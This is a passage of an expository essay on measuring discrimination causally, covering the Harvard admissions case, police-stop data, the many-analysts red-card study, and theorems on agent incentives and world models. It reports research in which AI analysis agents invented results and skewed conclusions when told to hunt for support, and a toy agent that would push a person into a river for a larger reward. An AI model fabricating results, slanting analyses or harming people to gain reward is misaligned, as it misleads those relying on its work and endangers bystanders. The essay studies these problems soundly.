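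A name-swap audit changes the name on an application but keeps everything else that the applicant's sex may have affected. Suppose a model that screens job applications recommends 60% of them for an interview whether the name at the top is a man's or a woman's, so the audit finds no gap. Suppose also that the model recommends only 45% of applications that mention a career break, and that women take more breaks to raise children. Women will then get fewer interviews, and many of them would not have taken a break had they been men. A name swap cannot detect this because it leaves the break in the text, which is the same mistake as switching A on the form and leaving the test score at 3.

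A gap between names can also be hard to interpret. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which typically black names made people think of lower social class and criminal records. If a language model has learned similar associations, part of the gap between Greg and Jamal may reflect class. The auditor has to decide whether to count that part as an effect of race or choose names that reduce it. Mossé and colleagues also observe that a degree from Howard University, a historically black institution, carries a different meaning beside a white-sounding name. Changing only the name on such an application creates an unusual white applicant.

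The prompt pairs of Demir and colleagues, one of the two methods for language models described earlier, change only a signal of race or sex. The rewritten records of Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran also change the supposed effects of race or sex, so they come closer to describing a different life.

### Could more knowledge settle the choice?

Science has settled part of the question of what race is. Few researchers still defend the view that human beings fall into a small number of biological races, and a causal model that relies on it is factually wrong. Psychologists can also test what a name or a face leads people to believe, and whether different signs of the same race have the same effect.

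But somebody who knew all this would still have to choose among several counterfactuals. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism? Limitations in Envisioning Fair Counterfactuals* draws on disability studies to argue that these limitations are partly political, because different accounts of a social group lead to systematically different causal quantities. None of these quantities has to be a mistake. A court deciding whether an employer rejected somebody for being black can change the perceived race and leave the applicant's schooling alone. A university that wants to know what an applicant might have achieved with better opportunities has to let the schooling change.

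Once people agree on the purpose, much of what remains is factual, and they may not need to agree on what race is. Two lawyers who both want to know whether officers arrested drivers fairly after a search can use the New Orleans estimate for that stage, even if one is a constructivist about race and the other has no view. They will still disagree if one represents a driver who says the police should never have searched the car, because that lawyer will want the court to start with the decision to search.

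## What happened when experts disputed discrimination from the same data?

People who agree on which counterfactual matters still have to estimate it. In several disputes about discrimination, skilled analysts worked from the same records, so we can check whether skill and shared data were enough for them to agree.

### Harvard's personal rating

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Each side hired a prominent economist to model Harvard's admissions records. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiff, found a penalty for being Asian American, while David Card, for Harvard, found no statistically significant effect.

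Discrimination is hard to judge from the raw admission rates alone. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) excludes recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff. Harvard admitted 5.1% of the remaining Asian American applicants and 4.9% of the white ones, but the Asian American applicants had stronger academic records. There were 42% more white applicants than Asian American applicants overall, but over 45% more Asian American applicants than white ones in the top tenth by grades and test scores.

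The experts' answers depended heavily on the *personal rating*, a score that admissions officers gave for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Asian Americans received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. According to History News Network, Harvard says the rating draws on the whole application, including essays, letters of recommendation and interview reports.

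Suppose 1,000 Asian American and 1,000 white applicants have identical academic records. Admissions officers give a high personal rating to 200 of the Asian Americans and 250 of the white applicants, and the college admits one in five of those with a high rating and nobody else. It admits 4% of the Asian Americans and 5% of the white applicants. An analyst who leaves the rating out of the model finds a one-percentage-point gap, while an analyst who compares applicants with the same rating finds none.

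The admissions figures are the same whether officers gave lower ratings to equally impressive Asian Americans or white applicants' essays and letters showed more of the qualities the college wanted. In the first case, it is right to leave the rating out of the analysis, because the rating is how the discrimination happens. In the second, it is right to include it, because it may be the only record of those qualities.

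Arcidiacono and colleagues left the personal rating out of their preferred model. They estimated that treating Asian Americans as white applicants would raise their chance of admission by about one percentage point, or 19%. Adding the rating reduced this estimated penalty by less than half. Card included the rating, fitted a separate model for each year, kept the athletes and the other special groups, and used some variables that Arcidiacono had omitted. Arcidiacono and colleagues say that Card's model also shows a significant penalty if one removes only the personal rating.

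They also argue that the rating itself was biased. Asian Americans received lower personal ratings even though they were stronger on the recorded characteristics that usually go with high ones. They say that accepting such a rating as a control would provide "a blueprint for how to discriminate", since any employer could invent a subjective score and use it to mark people down.

In a report filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card replied that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that Arcidiacono had no good reason to exclude it. He also pointed out that the two groups differed in more than academic achievement. If white applicants were stronger in ways that only the rating captured, the effect of those strengths would look like discrimination in a model that left the rating out. Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that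 a group with stronger recorded characteristics is usually stronger on the unrecorded ones too. That presumption is reasonable, but someone who thinks academic and personal strengths are largely separate need not accept it.

The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled for Harvard in 2019. She accepted that Asian Americans had received lower personal ratings than comparable white applicants, and that nobody had fully explained the difference. But she saw merit in both ways of modelling admissions and did not think the statistics alone proved intentional discrimination. She gave weight to the testimony of admissions officers, and noted that the plaintiff had produced no application file showing hostility towards Asian Americans. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2020.

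The Supreme Court reversed the result in 2023 without deciding which economist was right. It held that Harvard's open use of race to favor some groups, mainly black and Hispanic applicants, violated the guarantee of equal protection. The majority's objections did not depend on the personal rating. It said that the program had no measurable goals or end point, that it relied on stereotypes, and that favoring some applicants for limited places necessarily disadvantages others.

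The main missing fact in the Harvard dispute is how the same officers would have rated the same files if they had thought the applicants were white. Harvard could have investigated this by asking officers to re-rate the files with names and other signs of race removed, though some essays would still have revealed the applicant's race. Without such evidence, each expert had to make a modelling choice.

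Better evidence about the officers would still have left a question of values. Letters from teachers and school counsellors influenced the personal rating and may have been less favourable to Asian Americans. Burroughs did not hold Harvard responsible for any effect of race on those letters. Someone who thinks a college should correct for biased letters could accept all her findings about the officers and still call the ratings unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the Harvard case as a prominent clash of causal experts, and argue that analysts often present such moral choices as purely statistical.

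### Police records that leave out the people nobody stopped

The Harvard experts had records of everyone who applied, but police records usually cover only the people officers stopped. In a 2019 study that drew partly on such records, the economist Roland Fryer found racial bias in the use of lower-level force but not in police shootings. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argue that this kind of analysis can hide bias if race affects whom officers stop.

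Suppose officers encounter 1,000 black and 1,000 white civilians in similar circumstances. In each group, 100 encounters involve a serious crime, and officers stop the civilian in every one. Another 300 encounters in each group involve slightly suspicious behaviour, for which officers stop only the black civilians.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
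| Stops for serious crimes | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for slightly suspicious behaviour | 300 | 0 |
| Uses of force in the serious stops | 40 | 30 |
| Uses of force in the other stops | 30 | 0 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 17.5% | 30% |
| Force as a share of all encounters | 7% | 3% |

Black civilians suffered 40 more uses of force than they would have if officers had treated them as white. But an analyst who has only the records of stops sees that officers used force more often on the white people they stopped, and may conclude that the officers are biased against white people. Adjusting for time and place does not help if the records omit what made an encounter serious, such as the officer's sense of threat.

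Knox and colleagues used New York's records for 2003 to 2013 and corrected for bias in stops. Without the correction, they would have estimated that officers handcuffed about 10,000 black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, and that 10% of the force used against these groups was discriminatory. With the correction, the estimates were about 56,000 and 39%.

The correction depends on the share of these stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. Knox and colleagues put this share at about a third, based on earlier research. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published an erratum, *Corrigendum*, concerning a table that uses such shares and gives separate results for black and Hispanic civilians.

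By a rough calculation, the total amount of discriminatory force depends heavily on the share of stops that depended on race. If officers use force as often in these stops as in others, a third of all force is discriminatory because a third of the stops should not have happened. Adding 10% of the force in the remaining stops brings the total to about 40%. If only one stop in ten depended on race, the total would be 19%.

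Knox and colleagues also assume that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would ignore a black or Hispanic one. This could be false if, for example, officers suspect white visitors to a mostly black neighbourhood of buying drugs. Excluding all stops for suspected drug deals gave similar results. A stronger assumption is that officers meet people of different races in comparable circumstances, once we adjust for what the records contain. Knox and colleagues say nobody can test this without data on people the police did not stop.

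Other researchers questioned how far the criticism extends. In 2022 Johann Gaebler and colleagues argued that even if arrests were biased, analysts can still measure discrimination at a later stage, such as a prosecutor's decision to charge someone, provided they have records of everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. This argument seems right for prosecutors, who work largely from files, but it is harder to apply to the use of force, where the officer who made the stop also saw how the person behaved. The same year, Qingyuan Zhao and colleagues objected that an effect among people already stopped is hard to interpret, and proposed comparing the risk of force across all encounters instead. But they agreed that the usual method could severely underestimate the disparity.

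Much of this disagreement comes from missing facts. Knox and colleagues show that, under their other assumptions, analysts could calculate the overall effect if they also knew the total number of encounters for each race. In the table above, we can use the two totals of 1,000 to calculate that black civilians faced more than twice the risk of force.

Researchers have since found a way to get the missing data for speeding. Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues used location data from more than 200,000 Lyft ride-hailing drivers in Florida, which showed how fast they drove whether or not the police stopped them. The researchers reported in 2025 that minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. *Science* published the study alongside a commentary by Knox and Mummolo (2025), *New Data Fill Long-Standing Gaps in the Study of Policing*.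 Anyone who had attributed the disparity in tickets entirely to differences in speed would have to give up that explanation.

A dispute about fatal shootings ended more completely. In 2019 David Johnson and colleagues looked only at people whom the police had killed, found that most were white, and inferred that there was no bias against minorities. Knox and Mummolo pointed out that this would follow only if officers encountered white and minority civilians equally often. If officers encounter 9,000 white and 1,000 black people and shoot six white people and four black people, most victims are white, but black people are six times as likely to be shot. Johnson and colleagues retracted their paper in 2020, saying they had carelessly described what their data could show. People still disagree about bias in police shootings, but both sides could check why this argument failed.

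### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

Paid experts and authors defending their own papers have reasons to disagree. In Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, the analysts had much less at stake. Twenty-nine teams of volunteers, 61 people in all, used the same data on professional soccer players to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues in England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

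The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect in this direction, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

All the teams accounted for the number of games a player had played under a referee, but otherwise they used 21 different combinations of control variables. Three teams added no other controls, and only the player's position appeared in more than half of the analyses. Some teams controlled for a player's club or league. Others objected that the data recorded these only once, in 2014, although many of the red cards dated from earlier in players' careers.

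Expertise did not explain the spread. The nine teams with the most statistical training and teaching experience found a significant effect slightly more often (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much as those of the other teams. The final estimates still had the range above after peer review, in which each team received comments from about five others. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for teams whose plans reviewers had more confidence in and 1.28 for the rest.

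The analysts' beliefs moved closer together after they had seen and discussed everyone's results. By the end, 78% agreed that darker-skinned players received more red cards and that the reason was unknown, but the analysts had not agreed on whether referees were biased.

A later reanalysis traced much of the spread to an unclear question. Some teams had compared how often players received red cards, while others had tried to isolate bias by comparing players who were alike in other ways. The reanalysis addressed only the second question and ran 486 plausible models. All gave odds ratios above 1, and the standard deviation of those ratios was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams.

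But the models could all give the same result and still be wrong. The data did not include how many minutes each player spent on the field, and an omitted factor like this would need only a fairly weak link to skin tone and red cards to make the effect insignificant. Better records could settle that, but whether to adjust for position is partly a question of values, because coaches' stereotypes might push darker-skinned players into positions where fouls are more common. A referee could reasonably deny responsibility for where coaches play them, but a league that wanted to treat its players fairly might not want to adjust for position.

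### Do AI analysts agree with one another?

Researchers can now repeat such experiments with AI agents, programs that write and run their own analysis code. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four language models almost 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one about red cards. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. Another AI system rejected about a third of the analyses for problems such as invented results. The remaining analyses still differed widely, and often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

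The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. Agents encouraged to hunt for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without further encouragement, made a modest difference. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had language models each write an analysis in a single attempt and found that identical instructions did not guarantee identical answers.

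Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs mattered more. They gave AI agents opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and asked them all to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, the gap between the two camps' results was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. The camps' results were almost the same at first, but diverged as the agents tried more models. When the data showed a negative association, an agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

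Reviewers could not easily tell which side had gone wrong. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses. Three statistically trained people reviewed each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31. Both sides' analyses passed at similar rates.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, obtained a different result on the same immigration question. Giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions, and their estimates stayed broadly close to those of human teams. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one of 100 models to report. But when Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, one of the two systems endorsed it in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

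Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses. On whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of about 5%. Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged, and peer review had not brought the soccer analysts closer together either.

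Seeing the five top-rated reports made agents that used the same kind of measure agree much more closely, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

The agents agreed more when the question left less room for interpretation. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents from a different company. The gap between buying and selling prices has a fairly standard measure, and the typical estimate from each company's agents was that it fell by 6.2% a year. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's. A judge could have used such agents to check Arcidiacono's and Card's calculations, but would first have had to tell the agents whether to include the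 personal rating.

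## Could a more capable AI escape the conflict by predicting and modelling better?

The AI agents that disagreed about red cards and immigration could use only the data they were given. A more capable AI could look for better data, predict more accurately and learn how its environment works. There is a serious case that this would end the conflict over fairness, because the impossibility theorems do not apply when prediction is perfect.

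### What happens when errors become rare

Suppose again that two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and that a predictor has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true-positive rate in both groups. Now suppose both figures rise to 0.99. In the first group, the predictor flags 495 of the 500 people with the outcome and 5 of the 500 without it. In the second group, it flags 198 of the 200 with the outcome and 2 of the 800 without it.

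| PPV and true-positive rate | False-positive rate, base rate 50% | False-positive rate, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.25% |

The first group's rate is always four times the second's, but in the last row of the table the gap is less than one percentage point. ProPublica objected that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk score. If the figure had been only 1%, few people would still be arguing about it. Better prediction could therefore make the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds too small to matter in practice.

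Better prediction does not help achieve statistical parity, because the base rates still differ. Accuracy is also measured against whatever the records contain. If the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, an auditor who checks only the error rates of a nearly perfect predictor of arrests will find almost nothing wrong.

Some outcomes may also be impossible to foresee. Whether a defendant commits a crime within two years depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job or running into an old friend. It can also depend on what the court does, since a defendant might reoffend if the court only releases him but not if it also finds him work. In that case, there is no single fact about whether he "will reoffend" for an AI to predict, and somebody has to decide which options the court should consider.

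Even perfect prediction would leave one of the original disagreements unresolved. In the county where employers turn black applicants away, some of the black defendants whom a perfect predictor flags would have stayed out of trouble if an employer had hired them. Someone can accept that every prediction is correct and still think these defendants should not spend longer in jail because employers turned them away.

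### Must a capable agent know what causes what?

Answering that objection, or even stating it precisely, takes causal knowledge, which accurate prediction does not always require. An insurer can use the color of a car to predict accidents whether or not the color causes any. The cause matters once something changes, for example when the insurer's customers all repaint their cars. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

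In their set-up, an agent observes some facts, makes a decision, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or shifting its values. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. If it still makes the best decision after every such intervention, and after every random mixture of them, then its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its score.

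The proof looks for the mixtures of scenarios at which the best decision switches. Suppose a lending agent gains 1 from each borrower who repays and loses 1 on each who defaults, and we want to know the probability r that an applicant would repay if all applicants lost their jobs. We tell the agent that with probability q every applicant is certain to repay, and that otherwise they have all lost their jobs. Lending is profitable if the overall chance of repayment is above 50%. If the agent starts lending when q reaches 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so r is 0.375. The agent could not have switched at the right point without somehow taking into account how job loss affects repayment.

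An agent whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal still yields an approximate model, which may leave out weaker causal links. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment, which is true of a risk score treated only as a prediction. It also fails in a few finely balanced environments.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change things. A world model here means the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. To extract one of these probabilities, we can offer the agent a choice of two goals: make the transition happen at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which its choice switches shows how likely the transition is. If P is the true probability, n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle,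 and δ its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps must have the probability right to within about 7.5 percentage points. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the margin shrinks to 0.75 points. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model.

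These theorems make it plausible that very capable AI systems will know a lot about causes. Richens and Everitt suggest that such systems' models could support causal definitions of fairness, which some critics had called impractical because causal models are hard to learn. But the models in both theorems predict the effects of interventions, which is not enough for counterfactual fairness. In the two-coin example, an agent could predict the result of every intervention on sex without knowing which of the two models is right. If the agent also had to cope with changes in how reserved employees are, it would have to learn which kind of manager the company has. But it would still face the same uncertainty wherever chance affected the ratings.

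Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of this limit. It assumes less than the earlier theorems did, since agents need to do well only on average and may choose at random. If an agent is perfect on all the test goals, its behaviour reveals every transition probability exactly. But that behaviour does not reveal what would have happened in the same instance under a different action, unless each action in that world has only one possible result. The paper also extends part of the theory to agents that observe only some of their surroundings, as does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

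The theorems show that an agent that copes with every intervention must have a causal model, but not that any amount of training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them. Nobody can intervene on applicants' race, so an AI may never have to show that it could cope with such a change. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent that can reach any goal in a fixed environment may still not know which of two things causes the other if it always observes them together. For example, a lending agent might plan well without knowing whether living in a neighbourhood lowers people's income or low income leads them to live there.

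An experimenter with the right access can sometimes observe a nested counterfactual directly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input about one individual. Suppose one program screens job applications and another sets the starting salary. An experimenter could give the first program a man's name and the second a woman's for the same applicant. No experimenter can vary an applicant's schooling this way, and Park and Lee stress that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even when no experiment can observe it.

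In such cases the best answer an AI can give may be that the question has no definite answer. *CausalT5k* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, includes counterfactuals to which the correct reply is "conditional", for example because an event had two causes, either of which would have been enough to produce it.

### AI systems as causal modellers

Unlike the discovery algorithms that gave three different graphs for the Adult census data, language models can draw on knowledge of what the variables mean, so they can reject an arrow from income to age without seeing any data. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) combines this knowledge with statistics. Its program ranks pairs of variables by how strongly they are associated and how confident the language model is about them, then queries the model about whether one causes the other. It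 adds an arrow if the answer is yes and the arrow would not create a cycle.

For a test with a known answer, they generated artificial data from a graph based on the Adult dataset, with 15 variables and 28 arrows. Sex and race affected income directly, but age did not. Their program was the only one of the seven methods compared that found both direct effects without adding a false one for age. About 79% of its arrows were correct, but it found only 46% of the true ones, so it underestimated the total bias. Asking the language model about every pair of variables recovered 81% of the true arrows, but only a third of the arrows it drew were correct, and the false ones included a direct effect of age. Two purely statistical methods found no route from sex, race or age to income, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the discrimination.

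This is encouraging, but the test favors language models. The researchers took the true graph from earlier work on fairness, and a model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned the same expectations about sex, education and income. Zanna and Sano warn that such models may also have learned stereotypes. A graph based on common beliefs would be least reliable where people dispute those beliefs.

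A graph can also be mostly right and still give the wrong verdict on fairness. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed several complete graphs for data on Alzheimer's disease, merged the best ones and then improved the result. Over five runs, the final graphs differed from the true graph by an average of 9.4 arrows, compared with 13.0 and 17.8 for two other ways of questioning the same model.

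In the true graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume, and the effect is clearly negative. The most accurate method missed this effect in all five runs. It nearly always left out the arrow from sex to brain volume. This is only one of nineteen arrows, but the whole effect depends on it. In four runs the method gave sex no arrows, which an auditor could easily take as evidence of fairness. In three of those four, the model had deleted every arrow from sex during the final step, when it was instructed to remove weakly justified ones. Across all three methods, 12 of the 15 runs gave the wrong verdict.

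The model in that study was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. But the problem with judging a graph by its overall accuracy applies to any model. Nagesh and colleagues recommend checking the specific routes a conclusion depends on, which is harder outside an experiment because nobody has the true graph.

### When accuracy rewards unfairness

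Even if an AI has the right causal model, what it does with the model depends on its objective, which is usually accuracy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses objectives using causal graphs that also contain a decision and a score to maximise. A policy is a rule for making the decision from the available inputs, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would sometimes change the decision.

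"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair if and only if the protected attribute has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to it. If the attribute is race, each of these policies treats some applicant differently than it would have if the applicant's race had been different. If there is no response incentive, at least one optimal policy does not respond to race, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

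In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. To see where a response incentive is possible, we first delete the arrows to the prediction from inputs that add nothing once we know the others, which removes the arrow from gender. We then look for a remaining chain of arrows from each protected attribute to the prediction. The chain from race through high school remains, so pursuing accuracy can create an incentive for unfairness by race but not by gender.

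Suppose students from one high school average 3.4 at university and students from another average 3.0. The most accurate predictor gives each applicant their school's average. If an applicant from the second school would have gone to the first had her race been different, she gets 3.0 instead of 3.4 because of her race, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair. A crude predictor that gave everyone 3.2 would be counterfactually fair. Here a more capable AI would be less fair than an incompetent one because it would do what its developers trained it to do, which is to predict accurately.

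Everitt and colleagues propose hiding the high school from the predictor. This removes the response incentive but leaves gender as the only input, and gender doesn't help predict grades. The best remaining policy predicts the same grade for everyone, much like the lottery in the simulated college. The university could add other inputs, such as essays, but a capable AI might work out the school from those. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor that gained access to race, perhaps through an unforeseen correlation, would use it.

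The university could instead change the objective to reward predictions of what students would achieve after equally good schooling. That would remove the incentive to respond to race, at least in this graph. The change resembles Kusner and colleagues' proposal to replace the outcome, and an admissions officer who wants to know who will pass the first year could object to it, as a bank might.

### How training can add unfairness to fair data

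An objective can also create a gap between groups that was not in the data. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this *introduced unfairness* and measures it by comparing the gap in the predictions with the gap in the actual outcomes.

In one of their examples, a company predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test from whether they studied mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied mathematics, the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the objective rewards correct yes-or-no predictions, the best predictor passes every mathematician and fails every statistician. It therefore predicts success for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 points. If the objective instead rewards accurate probabilities,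 the best predictor uses the same information but outputs 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, and the gap stays at 1.2 points.

In the other main example, the labels are entirely fair. Half of the men and half of the women on a music course have high aptitude. Whatever their sex, 95% of the students with high aptitude pass the final test, as do 5% of the rest. The predictor's only input is the result of a biased initial test. All the men with high aptitude pass this test, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do, along with 5% of the students without high aptitude. The most accurate predictor gives students who passed the initial test about a 90% chance of passing the final one, and those who failed about a 10% chance. On average it gives men a 52% chance and women a 48% chance, although half of each group will pass.

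The predictor underrates women because its inputs don't distinguish failures caused by low aptitude from failures caused by the biased test. Adding each student's sex as an input raises the prediction for women who failed the initial test from about 10% to 14%, and men and women then both average 50%. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the protected attribute always removes the incentive to introduce a gap, provided the objective rewards accurate probabilities. The insurer that needed data on race to interpret the choice of a red car was a simple case of this. Women who passed the initial test may still object, because their prediction falls slightly, from 90.5% to 90.3%.

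Greater capability can remove this kind of unfairness. A perfectly accurate predictor never introduces any, because its predictions match the outcomes. But comparing predictions with outcomes treats the outcomes as the standard, so it can't detect unfairness already in them.

We also cannot judge the routes in the data separately from the routes in the predictor. Suppose reviewers value both degrees equally but add a point to every man's score and subtract one from every woman's. A program trained to predict their scores from the degree alone will give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because most mathematicians are men. Many people would call the route through the degree fair. It carried no effect of sex in the reviewers' scores, but in the program's scores it gives men an average advantage of 0.72 points.

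### Telling an agent which routes to ignore

If the objective causes the trouble, developers could write the permitted routes into it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for a different purpose, to stop AI agents from manipulating things they should leave alone. They call part of the environment, such as a user's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. The agent's score counts the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

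They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent could push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short path. An agent with a *path-specific objective* scores each plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path.

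The calculation uses the same nested counterfactual as a path-specific effect. It gives the score the agent would get if it acted one way while the delicate part took the value it would have had under some default action. We could apply this to an AI that runs a bank's advertising and lending, and could raise profits by discouraging applications from a minority neighbourhood. If the bank marks the applicant pool as delicate, the AI gets no credit for changing who applies.

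Somebody must then choose the default. Suppose the bank advertised only in wealthy areas last year. The AI could score its plans against last year's applicants, or against the people who would have applied had the bank advertised everywhere. Using last year's applicants treats the old advertising pattern as neutral. Farquhar and colleagues offer several ways to set the default, and recommend using the behaviour of a policy that the developers trust, where they can simulate it.

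The method also needs quantities that experiments can't identify, except for effects one step ahead, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. And removing an incentive doesn't guarantee a good result. In a simulation of article recommendations, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

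Farquhar and colleagues leave drawing the causal graph to the developers and say that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. A capable AI could help by proposing arrows and testing them. But those tests can't settle what should be labelled "delicate", and Farquhar and colleagues describe that choice as "a complicated ethical decision".

### The county judge and the capable AI

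Suppose a judge in the county with discriminatory employers could consult an AI far better at prediction and causal modelling than any analyst. Some of the judge's questions would get much better answers:

| Question | What greater capability could contribute |
|---|---|
| Do arrest records reflect conduct or patrols? | An answer, if the AI can obtain the missing records or suggest a workable experiment |
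| How much of the difference in risk runs through unemployment? | A better estimate, and an account of the assumptions behind it |
| Does the risk score widen the gap in the records? | A reliable check, and often a remedy |
| Would this defendant have reoffended had he been white? | A narrower range of answers, once somebody has said what "had he been white" would change |
| Should the score predict arrests, offences or something else? | The likely consequences of each choice |
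| May the route through unemployment raise a defendant's score? | An estimate of who would gain and who would lose under each answer |

The first three questions are factual. The fourth is too, once somebody has fixed its meaning, though the evidence may never settle it. The last two ask what the court should do. Knowing the consequences could still change people's minds. If the AI found that a job programme would remove most of the extra risk at little cost, the judge might no longer have to choose between public safety and fairness to the defendant.

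Where such a remedy is not available, the court could let the AI answer the last two questions as well. The AI would need a standard for answering them. It would count the route through unemployment if its developers told it to minimise crime, but not if they told it never to pass on the effects of discrimination. It could instead try to infer the standard from how people in the county behave, but those people include both sides of the dispute.

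## Does agreement on the facts end disagreement about values?

Philosophers have long asked whether people on opposite sides of a moral dispute would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Their arguments are easiest to judge on a single case. Ruth and Tom sit on the pay committee of a city that pays its male workers an average of $10,000 a year more than its female workers. They accept the same causal graph of this gap. Being a man adds $1,000 directly. The other $9,000 comes through occupation, because more of the women are care workers and more of the men are refuse collectors, whom the city pays better. Ruth and Tom both want to get rid of the $1,000, but Tom considers occupation a fair route from sex to pay and Ruth considers it unfair. Like people arguing over the invented firm's salaries, they disagree about what the city owes even though they agree on every number.

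### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a classic account of such disputes in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). People *disagree in belief* when one believes something the other denies. They *disagree in attitude* (Stevenson first wrote "in interest") when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged.

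Suppose one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. The first points out that the film stars Greta Garbo, and the second replies that Toscanini is conducting. Either piece of news might end the argument, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. Stevenson concluded that evidence can resolve a disagreement in attitude to the extent that it comes from a disagreement in belief.

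How often agreement on the facts ends disagreement about values depends on what people are like, and Stevenson saw "little reason to believe" that it always does. He imagined two people arguing about whether the state should support the unemployed. They might know all the consequences and still disagree because one is sympathetic and the other cold, or because one is poor and the other rich. He thought no rational method could settle such a disagreement, although one of them might move the other by describing vividly how the poor live.

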